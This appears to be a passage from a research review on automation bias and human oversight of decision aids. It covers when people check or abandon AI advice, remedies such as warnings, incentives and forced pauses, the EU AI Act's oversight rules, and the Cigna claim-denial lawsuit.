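None of these experiments combines a standing delegation to a decision aid, a deliberate change in load or time pressure, and a measurement of when people withdraw the delegation. A future experiment could let people delegate a long series of decisions and, for half of them, make the aid less accurate partway through. Some participants in each half would also have a demanding second task. Researchers would measure how long people took to abandon the aid that became less accurate, and how many abandoned the one that stayed accurate. Without the second measurement, researchers could credit people with good judgment when they were simply quick to abandon any aid.

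Experiments should also record which outputs participants look at. If load halves the number of results a person sees, the earlier calculation implies that the aid will make twice as many decisions before she takes the work back, even if she learns just as much from each result. If participants under load look just as often and correctly report that the aid has become worse, but still keep using it, then load must be affecting the final step of taking the work back.

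## How much reflection does taking a decision back require?

How much reflection people need to take a decision back depends on why they would take it back. Suppose a woman lets an app choose and order her groceries every week. If she is vegetarian and a chicken arrives, she only has to notice that it isn't what she wanted. If the app is overpaying for rice, she has to compare prices at other shops to find out. She might also ask why she uses the app at all. Perhaps she started when she had a newborn, and now she has time to shop and would enjoy it. That is a reason to stop using the app even if it has never made a mistake, and checking its orders would not reveal it.

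Noticing a mismatch takes attention and some idea of what one wanted. Checking an output also takes time, evidence and skill. Reassessing the reasons for delegating takes the most reflection, because the person has to consider the arrangement that produced the latest output, not only the output itself.

Most researchers have measured noticing or checking. The people who received the wrong photograph only had to notice it, while the students supervising the spacecraft had to check a diagnosis against the gauges. Far fewer researchers have studied reassessment, and they have mostly looked at whether people keep track of how reliable an aid is, which is only one part of it. The trivia teams had to do this to decide when to mute an AI player. None of these experiments tested whether people notice that their original reasons for delegating no longer apply.

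### Rejecting wrong answers but still relying on the aid

People can reject some of an aid's wrong answers and still rely on it as much as before. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then had them reconsider five of their answers after talking to a chatbot. In one version, the chatbot argued for either the correct answer on all of the first four questions or the wrong answer on all of them. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. On the fifth question, the chatbot always argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt very sure of. The table shows how often participants gave up that answer.

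| | Chatbot right on the first four | Chatbot wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the correct answers relied much less on a chatbot that had been wrong. Among those who did not learn them, the chatbot's record made no reliable difference to how much they relied on it. When it disagreed with them on the first four questions, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. So they could partly tell good arguments from bad ones, but they did not use that judgment to decide how much to rely on the chatbot. This may have been reasonable, since nobody had confirmed that they were right to disagree.

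The 67% figure shows a drawback of tracking reliability well. These participants had correctly learned that the chatbot was usually right, so most of them gave up a correct answer the one time the chatbot was wrong.

People may also follow an adviser they know to be poor when they have no firm view of their own. In another version, 123 students learned the correct answer after each question, and the chatbot's last argument was about a question they felt unsure of. Students whose chatbot had been wrong four times rated it as often incorrect (5.6 on a seven-point scale), but 61% of them still adopted its final answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people would have switched by chance on such questions.

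The students could not tell why the chatbot had been wrong. They rated the possibility that it was mistaken (5.7) almost the same as the possibility that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). The reason matters when people reassess a delegation, because a chatbot that is bad at physics may still be useful for recipes, while one set up to mislead its users may not be safe for any task.

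These experiments come close to measuring reassessment, but participants had to talk to the chatbot about every question. Since they could reject its answers, the experiments measured how much they relied on it, but not whether they would have stopped consulting it if they could.

### Who catches errors?

If catching errors takes reflection, people who are better at reflection, or more inclined to it, should catch more of them. In their chatbot experiments, Shaw and Nave gave participants a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and a short questionnaire on need for cognition (the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking). They also asked how much participants trusted AI.

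In the first experiment, people with higher fluid intelligence were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong advice after opening the chat. Scoring one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of following it by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.44), which would lower an 80% chance to about 48%. Greater trust in AI multiplied the odds by about 3.5.

Need for cognition had no reliable effect on whether people followed wrong advice once they had opened the chat (odds ratio 0.74, 0.36 to 1.51). But people who scored higher on it opened the chat less often and solved more of the problems that the chatbot was set to get wrong. They may have avoided its errors mainly by working alone.

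In the second experiment, trust in AI strongly predicted whether people followed the chatbot, but fluid intelligence and need for cognition did not. This may not contradict the first result, because the analysis appears to have combined correct and wrong advice. Someone who follows more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice could follow the same share of advice overall as someone who can't tell them apart. The time limit did not reliably change how any of the traits related to following the chatbot.

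When Shaw and Nave combined their experiments, people who scored higher on either trait were more likely to correct the chatbot than to follow it. But they counted as correcting it only if they solved the problem. The intelligence test may therefore have predicted who could solve the problem, as well as who doubted the chatbot.

People also tend to rely less on an aid when they are more confident in their own answer. In the experiment summarised in the table above, each extra 10 percentage points of confidence in a first answer lowered the odds of switching to the chatbot's answer by about a quarter. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that pathologists with more experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the software. But the two-response experiments showed that confidence leads people to keep wrong answers as well as right ones.

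Pathologists who felt more confident while using the software relied on it more. Relying on an aid may itself raise confidence, which would make confidence a poor signal of when to check. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat and let them choose whether to see an AI system's advice, which always had an important step removed. People with less confidence in themselves and more in AI were more likely to ask for the advice. Those who chose to get it or relied on it wrote more detailed plans but failed to check it thoroughly and missed key information. In a second experiment, the researchers chose at random who saw the advice, and seeing it raised people's confidence in both the AI system and themselves.

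The evidence on working memory is thinner. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, a study of 100 adults, linked a gene to better decisions with imperfect automated aids. The researchers suspected that working memory explained the link, because people with greater working memory capacity had used automation more effectively in their earlier study of a simulated air defence task. They could not test this because they had not measured the 100 adults' working memory. Komori (2016), in *Effects of Working Memory Capacity on Metacognitive Monitoring*, had people remember words while listening to speech and found that those with greater capacity judged the accuracy of their own memories better. That skill could help someone decide when to check an aid, but the experiment did not include an aid.

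None of these correlations can show how much reflection people need at minimum to catch errors. They compare people with one another, so they can't show what happens when one person has less attention to spare than usual. A gradual relationship across a group could also appear if each person had a sharp threshold at a different level. Any threshold would depend on the task, since a chicken in a vegetarian's shopping takes far less thought to spot than a flawed argument about probability. To look for a threshold, researchers could give the same people increasingly hard memory tasks and record separately when they stop noticing mismatches, when their checks begin to fail, and when they stop adjusting their reliance on an aid that has become worse.

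### Do people need to reflect to stay in charge?

Even if reflection helps people catch errors, they may not need to reflect on every decision to remain in charge of it. Philosophers have approached this issue by asking what makes an action a person's own. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. In his example, an addict wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire, so when he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he rejects. Gerald Dworkin similarly defined autonomy as the capacity to examine one's motives critically and to accept them or try to change them. He added that influences such as manipulation must not subvert this reflection.

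Both accounts leave room for delegation. Dworkin used the example of Odysseus, who chose to give up control for a while and had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Similarly, someone who, on reflection, wants a filter to sort her mail does not have to approve how it handles each message.

But people's approval is weak evidence that they are in charge. The participants in Johansson's experiment sincerely defended faces they had rejected seconds earlier. If seeing an AI system's advice makes people more confident in the system, as Colombatto and colleagues found, someone may approve of relying on it partly because she already does. Dworkin's emphasis on the capacity to change is more useful because researchers can test whether people stop relying on an aid that gets worse. The participants who never learned the correct answers show that this capacity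 depends on information as well as reflection.

Joseph Raz gave a reason not to judge every case for oneself. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. They should then treat its directives as replacing some of those reasons, rather than adding to them. Raz wrote mainly about political authority, but the argument extends to an accurate decision aid. Someone who works out every case herself and follows the aid only when it agrees with her will give the same final answers as she would have without it. Face matchers who did this would have gained nothing from a system far more accurate than they were.

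People who defer in this way can still reject absurd outputs. Raz pointed out that some mistakes in a long addition are obvious at a glance, such as a whole-number total when exactly one of the figures has a decimal part, while others can be found only by repeating the sum. A person can reject an obvious mistake without redoing the work the authority was supposed to save her. Raz also accepted that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Choosing whom to marry is a plausible example.

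Raz's argument applies only while the aid does better than the person using it, and following the aid gives her no evidence that it does. Somebody has to test the aid from time to time, but that need not be the user.

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues that people make plans because their time and attention are limited, and that constantly reconsidering those plans would use up the time and attention they save. People therefore need habits and policies about when to reconsider. Bratman judges a failure to reconsider largely by whether the habit behind it serves the person well over time. By that standard, a doctor's habit of checking only unusual doses might be reasonable even if it lets through an error in an ordinary-looking one. Another doctor might catch the same error by chance and still have a bad habit.

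However, a habit can outlast the conditions that made it sensible. For example, a user may still rarely look at an aid's outputs after the aid has gotten worse. A policy also fails if a busy person won't notice its trigger.

### When deference goes wrong

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that some deference to automated systems impairs people's agency. They define epistemic deference as treating another agent's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of its source. They accept that this can be rational, particularly when a system far outperforms people on tasks that they can't verify in a reasonable time. They object to what they call strong automation bias, in which someone attends to evidence against a system's output and follows the output anyway. They regard weak automation bias, in which the person never consults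 the evidence, as closer to negligence.

In one example from Jovchevski and colleagues, software classifies a spot on a patient's lung as benign. The radiologist sees that the spot has spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily. He knows both are warning signs and concludes that the spot is probably not benign, but he sends the patient home because he considers the software more reliable than himself. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that he has not governed his own action, because it conflicts with what he believes.

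They concede that this argument doesn't cover someone who is unsure of her own judgment and trusts the system more, since following it is then consistent with her beliefs. In such cases, they ask whether she trusts the system less as evidence of its errors mounts. One mistake need not change her overall view of the system, but past some threshold her continued deference becomes hard to justify.

They don't give a figure for the threshold, and no single figure would suit every case. Suppose a person is 95% sure that an aid is right nine times in ten, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is right only half the time. After one error, she should be about 79% sure that the aid has the higher accuracy, and after a second in a row, about 43%. Roughly three correct outputs would offset each error. Someone who started out less sure should lose confidence sooner. This assumes that she finds out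 which outputs were wrong.

It is unclear how often people knowingly follow a system against their own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the negative consultations in Rosbach's experiment, but those pathologists may not have remembered their own earlier estimates. Only one of the spacecraft students who wrongly followed the aid in the second experiment had clearly taken in the contradictory readings. An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues also describe, provides better evidence. Participants first judged whether another player would cooperate with them. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI system encouraged them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

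Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that when a decision could gravely harm someone, a person who has seen evidence against an output can't justify following it just by saying that the system is usually right. This conflicts with Raz's view that people may serve others better by deferring. As with the face matchers, when a doctor disagrees with much more accurate software, the software is more likely to be right, so deferring would usually be better for the patient.

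Whether the doctor should defer in a particular case depends largely on whether she has relevant information that the software lacks. If she has only interpreted the same scan differently, the software's better record is a reasonable guide. If she knows about the patient's smoking and the software analysed only the scan, that record may not apply to this patient. Jovchevski and colleagues give a similar example of a loan officer who knows that the data behind a credit score included too few people with irregular incomes. When he assesses an applicant with such an income, he has a specific reason to doubt the score, even if it is accurate for most people.

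### When is a check worthwhile?

The benefit of a check depends on how likely the aid is to be wrong, how likely the person is to correct it and how much harm the correction would prevent. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, r the chance that checking leads the person to correct a wrong output, and L the loss this avoids. Let C be the cost of checking, f the chance that checking leads her to reverse a correct output, and M the loss this causes. A check is worthwhile if

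p × r × L > C + (1 − p) × f × M.

Suppose that software approves a company's invoices for payment, and a bookkeeper can check each one first. These figures are invented. The software wrongly approves 2% of invoices, at an average loss of £500. When the bookkeeper checks a wrong one, she stops it 70% of the time. Each check takes £4 worth of her time. She also blocks 1% of the valid invoices she checks, which costs £100 each in late fees and annoyed suppliers. The expected benefit of a check is

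0.02 × 0.7 × £500 = £7,

and the expected cost is

£4 + 0.98 × 0.01 × £100 = £4.98.

In quiet periods, she should check every invoice. At the end of the month, she is rushed, her time is worth twice as much because other work is waiting, and she catches only 40% of the errors in the invoices she checks. The benefit of a check falls to £4 and its cost rises to £8.98, so she should let ordinary invoices through. For an invoice from an unfamiliar supplier with a 10% chance of being wrong, the benefit is £20 and the cost £8.90, so she should still check it. A check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above about 1.4% in quiet periods and about 4.5% at the end of the month.

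Someone who checks less under pressure may be acting sensibly if she saves her checks for the cases most likely to be wrong. She can do this only if she notices what makes a case unusual. Noticing takes little effort compared with checking, but if pressure makes her worse at noticing, she can no longer tell which cases are worth checking.

The calculation treats each check separately, so it leaves out what she learns about the software. If she never checks ordinary invoices, she won't notice if their error rate rises from 2% to 10%. If she checked ten at random each month, at a time when she catches 70% of errors, she would find at least one error in about 52% of months at the higher rate and 13% at the lower rate. These checks can be worth making even when the chance of catching an error alone would not justify them.

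### Who decides when to check?

The bookkeeper could not work through this calculation for every invoice, because deciding whether to check would take as long as checking. As Bratman's argument implies, she needs a policy for when to check. But the person who checks an aid's outputs often doesn't set the policy, and may not be the one who benefits from the checks. If the company would lose the £500 from a missed error, but the bookkeeper would have to stay late to check, she has little personal reason to do so. A manager who cares mostly about how many invoices she processes may also discourage checks that would save the company money.

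Employers and regulators can also make it risky to disagree with an aid. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use software that predicts reoffending because it reduced their own professional risk, although many doubted its reliability. They also describe doctors who risk their reputations, or even their licences, if they depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, prescribing software that can get them flagged as overprescribers. More reflection would not help these people much, because they may already know that the output is wrong.

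Whoever sets the workload also decides how much checking is possible. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count an error as automation bias if an unreasonable workload kept the person from checking. They apply this to reports that Israeli military analysts spent only seconds on some of the targets proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in the Gaza war. In their view, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias, if the analysts could not reasonably have verified the targets.

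People can set a checking policy in advance, when they have time to think. The bookkeeper might decide on a quiet morning to check every invoice from a new supplier and every change of bank details, however busy she gets later. At the end of the month, she has to recognise those cases but doesn't have to reconsider how far to trust the software. The policy will fail if she is too rushed to recognise them, or if the software starts making a kind of error that she didn't foresee.

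People also can't learn from checking outputs that their reasons for delegating have lapsed. The woman with the grocery app could check every order without being reminded that she now has time to shop. She would need some other occasion to reconsider, such as her subscription's renewal date.

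## What helps people catch and reverse wrong decisions under pressure?

A remedy has to help with the step that is failing. Warning a doctor that her software makes mistakes may prompt her to check a dose, but it won't help her read a dosing table. Teaching her to read the table won't help if she never opens it. A remedy should also make people better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, since someone who simply overrides the aid more often can end up less accurate than it is. Researchers have tested most remedies on people who had one task and no tight deadline, so remedies that worked in those tests may not work for people who are hurried or busy.

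### Prompting people to check

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the aid makes mistakes. In *Check the box!*, 93 people, most of them psychology students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, and in each round the researchers planted three errors in its ratings. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' own pages.

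One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

The warning led people to check more. In the first round, the warned group opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information about applicants, compared with eight in the group with basic instructions. But the warned group did not reliably choose better applicants. Out of five choices, it got 4.39 right in the first round, against 4.10 for the basic group, and 4.39 in the second, against 4.46. It still rated its own decisions more highly (4.26 on a five-point scale, against 3.72).

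The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, because every group averaged more than four correct choices. Across all participants, those who opened more pages chose better, although careful people might do well for other reasons too. The researchers allowed ten minutes per round to imitate the pressure of a real job but did not compare this with a longer limit, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a warning still works when people are short of time.

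Seeing an aid fail seems to help more than being told that it might. *Check the box!* cites a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in which people who were exposed to an aid's errors during training later checked its output more. The spacecraft students described earlier were also less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis if they had seen one before, and they were doing other tasks at the same time. This is some evidence that seeing errors helps busy people, though nobody varied how busy the students were.

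The effect of one failure may fade as correct outputs accumulate. *Check the box!* therefore suggests planting errors in a system and pointing them out when people overlook them. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 cases a day with an aid that is wrong once in 500 cases, so she meets about one real error in a five-day week. If her employer plants one more each day, she meets about six a week. After ten weeks, the employer can also use the 50 planted errors to estimate what share she catches, to within about 14 percentage points. Each planted error takes up some of her time, and the employer has to make sure that the ones she misses never take effect.

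A more selective approach is to warn users only about particular outputs. Jovchevski and colleagues call these warnings defeaters. A defeater indicates that an output may be unreliable and requires the user to consult other evidence before deciding. This is less work for a busy person than following a general instruction to check everything. However, the system has to detect its own likely errors, and people may take the absence of a warning as a reason not to check. If warnings are frequent and usually unnecessary, people will probably learn to dismiss them, as clinicians do with drug alerts.

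### Paying people to be right

People may not check an answer even when they have a reason to. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful by combining payment with feedback. They recruited 450 people online to solve the same kind of reasoning problems with the same unreliable chatbot. For each correct answer, 238 of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery, and they learned after every problem whether they were right. The other 212 received neither payment for accuracy nor feedback, and neither group had a time limit.

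| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the problem without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Followed correct advice after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Participants with payment and feedback rejected more wrong advice and less correct advice, so they were more discerning as well as more suspicious. They rejected wrong advice about 5.4 times as often as correct advice, compared with about 1.6 times for people without payment and feedback. By the rule given earlier for yes-or-no questions, people with a ratio of 1.6 improve on an aid only if the aid is right less than about 62% of the time. With a ratio of 5.4, that limit rises to about 84%. Both limits would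 be lower for these problems because they have more than two possible answers.

Even so, participants with payment and feedback followed more than half of the wrong advice they saw. They also lost at least as much accuracy as the others when the chatbot was set to be wrong, scoring 18.7 percentage points lower than when they worked alone, compared with 11.7 points for the others. (The difference between these gaps is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be chance.) Payment and feedback seem to have made people work harder on every problem, including the one they solved alone. Those who worked out their own answer could then compare it with the chatbot's.

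Shaw and Nave always gave payment and feedback together, so they can't tell which one mattered. Employers can pay for accuracy more easily than they can give feedback. A recruiter, for example, rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Payment alone has weaker effects. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that an AI system almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In three of their five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while declining cost nothing. The following results come from an experiment in which 843 people were reminded of these stakes before every question.

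| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

With money at stake, people asked for the AI system's advice less often (4.5 times in six questions, down from 5.3) and gave more correct answers despite having access to it. In another experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, stakes again raised the share of correct answers, from 7% to 14%, which suggests that people were rejecting wrong advice they had seen. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked for answers elsewhere.

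But people with access to the AI system still rarely admitted that they didn't know. Under these stakes, someone who is less than 50% likely to be right should decline to answer. If the percentages in the table are shares of all the questions, people with the AI system and money at stake answered about 76% of questions wrongly and 16% correctly, losing an average of six cents per question. People without it lost about half a cent. In the first experiment with stakes, access to the AI system also raised people's confidence from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake. People who feel sure of a wrong answer have little reason to withhold it, even if they would lose money for being wrong.

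The option to decline could be particularly useful to people in a hurry. In Shaw and Nave's time-pressure experiment, many people who rejected the chatbot's answer did not find the right one in 30 seconds. People who can leave a case open only need to notice that something is wrong, and can work out the correct answer later. The film questions suggest that people may seldom use this option unless something else prompts them to. Marcoccia and colleagues did not vary time pressure, so they could not test whether hurried people use it more.

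In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested the effects of financial incentives and a deadline. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was wrong on half of the reviews. Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three conditions. In the first, a correct answer earned 50 cents. In the second, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the third, a correct answer earned 50 cents only if given within 30 seconds.

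People who could lose money spent 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. When the system highlighted the words behind its verdict, they corrected more of their mistakes and kept their correct answers just as often, but when it gave a written explanation, they did both slightly less often. The statistical models found no reliable effect of the possible loss on either measure, so neither pattern is firm evidence.

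The task helps explain why the extra effort achieved so little. People can tell these fake reviews from genuine ones only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and participants received no feedback after two practice reviews. A penalty can make people look harder without helping them learn what to look for.

The deadline lowered accuracy. Participants had time to spend 30 seconds on each review, their average without the timer, but spent only about 20. One said they ended up just going with the AI's decision in the timed part. An employer might therefore reduce some of the harm by removing a visible countdown, even without allowing more time. Haduong and Smith never combined the penalty with the deadline, so their experiment does not show whether a financial penalty helps people who are hurried.

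### Holding people accountable

There is better evidence that accountability can help busy people. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka and her co-workers (2000) had people do several tasks at once in a flight simulation. Participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions than when they had to answer only for their performance on a tracking task, or for nothing. Accountability seems to have affected which tasks they attended to.

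If a manager checks only how many cases a reviewer completes, the reviewer is in much the same position as the people who were held accountable for tracking. Holding people accountable for accuracy doesn't increase the total attention they have, so it could lead them to neglect another task. That helps only if the other task matters less.

The responsibility instruction in the dashboard experiment, by contrast, changed neither how much people checked nor which applicants they chose. *Check the box!* suggests that participants in any experiment expect the researchers to evaluate them, so the instruction may have added little. It also cites research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they made a decision, but not when they were responsible for its outcome. That explanation is less convincing, because the people given the instruction expected to explain their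 reasoning, which made them responsible for how they decided. A simpler possibility is that reading about a legal duty affects people less than knowing a manager will ask questions.

*Check the box!* reports that two-person crews in the flight simulations were as prone to automation bias as individuals. A second reviewer who sees the same recommendation may defer to it for the same reasons as the first, so an employer should not assume that requiring a second signature adds an independent check.

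### Making people think before they accept

Another group of remedies changes how an aid presents its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls these cognitive forcing functions, interruptions meant to make people analyse a decision instead of relying on a shortcut. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

An online study with 199 people tested three ways of presenting an AI system's suggestions. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but contained fewer. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and explained them. In the first version, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the second, they had to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds and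 saw a message that the system was supposedly processing the image.

Participants accepted wrong suggestions less often with the forcing functions than with two versions that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. But they still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better without any help.

People gave the lowest ratings to the forcing functions that reduced overreliance most, so users might avoid them if they can. The forcing functions were also more helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking than to those who don't, so they may be least helpful to the people who most readily accept an aid's answers.

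Buçinca and colleagues did not test these versions under a deadline. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to a day with 100 cases. Giving a first answer also takes time, and in Swaroop's experiment it did not improve average scores for people under time pressure.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose a more active kind of interruption, a "reflection machine" that presents users with questions about their reasoning before they act on a recommendation. A doctor, for example, might see a note that a patient is unusual, or a question about why the software reached its diagnosis or which less likely conditions she has considered.

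A doctor could defer to the reflection machine just as she defers to the diagnostic software. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that the risk is smaller because a reflection machine asks questions and doesn't supply facts. This is only partly reassuring, because a question can imply an answer. A doctor who hears "Have you considered pneumonia?" may reasonably infer that the system has flagged pneumonia as a possibility. She may also assume that nothing is wrong if the machine doesn't mention a problem.

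Their case for reflection machines rests mainly on argument, not experiments. They also accept that such systems suit only decisions that leave some time for reflection. For fast-moving work, they suggest asking the questions earlier, such as when a military team plans an operation. Like the bookkeeper's checking policy, asking earlier can't help with evidence that appears only later.

### Leaving time to reverse a decision

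People who decide in a hurry may do better if they can reverse the decision once the hurry has passed. Governments already give people extra time for some important choices. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2025) distinguishes waiting periods, which delay an action such as buying a gun or getting divorced, from cooling-off periods, which let consumers undo a large purchase or a contract. With a decision aid, a waiting period would delay the aid's action, while a cooling-off period would let the person undo the result afterwards.

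A waiting period delays everyone, including those who had already thought carefully. A cooling-off period also burdens the other party, who can't rely on the decision until the period ends.

Many people expect delay to make others more cautious. Grossmann asked members of the public to limit how many of 25 boxes another person could open in a game. Each box was worth $20, but one unknown box would wipe out all the winnings. Respondents expected the average player to take less risk if he had a day to think or could revise his choice the next day, but they set much the same limit with or without the delay. The experiment didn't test whether delay improves decisions.

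Going by the research on second answers, extra time will help most if the first decision was rushed or if new evidence is likely to arrive. Take the bookkeeper whose software approves invoices. Suppose that each working day there is a 10% chance that something reveals a wrong invoice, such as a query from a colleague or a statement from the supplier. If the company pays five working days after approval, the chance that the error comes to light in time is

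1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

With ten days it is about 65%. The longer delay can help only if something new arrives or someone plans to look again.

People also need a prompt to review a decision while they can still reverse it. Someone who has 14 days to undo a purchase may forget about it by the second day. A company could list a bookkeeper's month-end approvals for her on a quiet morning, when she has time to review them and can still stop the payments.

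### When people have no time to spare

Many of these remedies require time or attention, which people under pressure are short of. Accountability and payment encourage people to check, but don't make checking any faster. A forced wait or a set of questions makes each case take longer. Someone who is already too busy has to take the extra time from another case or task.

A simple calculation shows the problem. Let T be a reviewer's working time, N the number of cases, h the time she needs for the routine handling of each case, and v the time it takes to verify one output. The largest share of cases she can verify is

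(T / N − h) / v,

up to a maximum of all of them. Suppose that she has seven hours for 300 cases, or 84 seconds each. Routine handling takes 24 seconds and verification takes two minutes.

| Arrangement | Largest share she can verify |
|---|---|
| No change | 50% |
| A 30-second wait before every recommendation | 25% |
| 200 cases instead of 300 | 85% |
| Verification takes one minute instead of two | 100% |

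If a reviewer can do nothing useful during the wait, it halves the number of outputs she can verify. The people in the meal experiment could study the photograph while they waited, so they did not lose all of that time. But a reviewer with no spare time gains nothing from being told to slow down unless somebody also reduces her workload.

Fewer cases and easier verification give people time to check, but don't ensure that they do. The evidence that these changes would help is mostly indirect, such as the contrast between people watching gauges and doctors checking a chatbot's diagnosis. A better test would vary both the ease of verification and the time limit in one experiment.

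The two changes also have different costs. To cut the caseload from 300 to 200, an employer needs 50% more reviewers. Making verification quicker may require expensive software changes, but the employer doesn't pay for them again with every case.

An explanation helps people verify an aid's output if it directs them to evidence that could show the output to be wrong. For the spacecraft students, this might have been a display that put the actual nitrogen flow beside the flow the diagnosis predicted, so that nobody had to remember one number while looking up the other. Adding an explanation does not always make an output easier to verify, however. Buçinca and colleagues note that people often treat an explanation as a general sign that an aid is competent, and accept its errors more readily as a result.

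Organisations can make it easier for people to act on a doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that disagreeing becomes harder when an organisation requires an extensive justification for departing from a recommendation but none for accepting it. Over time, people may stop challenging the system even when they have good reasons. An employer could ask for the same short explanation either way, or let a reviewer pass a doubtful case to a colleague without having to prove that the output is wrong. These changes save effort when people are hurried and have little to spare, but making overrides easier will also lead to more mistaken ones.

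### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems, such as hiring software, be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, but it does not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

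Article 14 concerns what overseers can do, but it sets no minimum time for a review. With four seconds per case, a reviewer could have a working override button but no realistic chance of knowing when to use it. The article also relies on overseers' awareness of automation bias, but the dashboard experiment suggests that awareness can increase checking without improving decisions.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. In his view, the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable and let agencies and software suppliers avoid responsibility for the results. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review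 that justification before the agency adopts the system.

The experiments support the demand for evidence more clearly than the claim that people can't do the job. For example, most of the spacecraft students caught the wrong diagnosis when they could see the evidence and had time to use it. An agency could test its own reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they catch at their normal workload.

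### Seconds-long reviews at Cigna

A dispute over the American health insurer Cigna shows how little you can tell about a review from a human signature. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, software that Cigna used to compare the procedure on a medical claim with the patient's diagnosis. According to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025), ProPublica found that Cigna had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, and that its doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

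At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours in total, compared with 5,000 hours if the doctors had spent one minute on each. A doctor can't open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the average is more consistent with approving many denials at once. It does not show how many of the denials were wrong.

Cigna rejected the report's account. It said PxDx was a simple tool that checked the billing codes of common, low-cost procedures so that Cigna could pay doctors faster. It also said the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. Patients could still face a bill if Cigna refused to pay.

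Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) explains that state law requires medical professionals to review claims in a "thorough, fair, and objective" way, and that the case raises the question of whether an algorithm can do so. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that doctors signed off on denials in batches, and that Cigna knew only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal, while most would pay the bill themselves or go without the procedure.

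If the 0.2% figure is right and applied to these denials, only about 600 of the 300,000 would have led to an appeal, even though the decisions were reversible in principle. Appeals rely on patients to notice and correct errors, and patients may be ill and may not know that software was involved.

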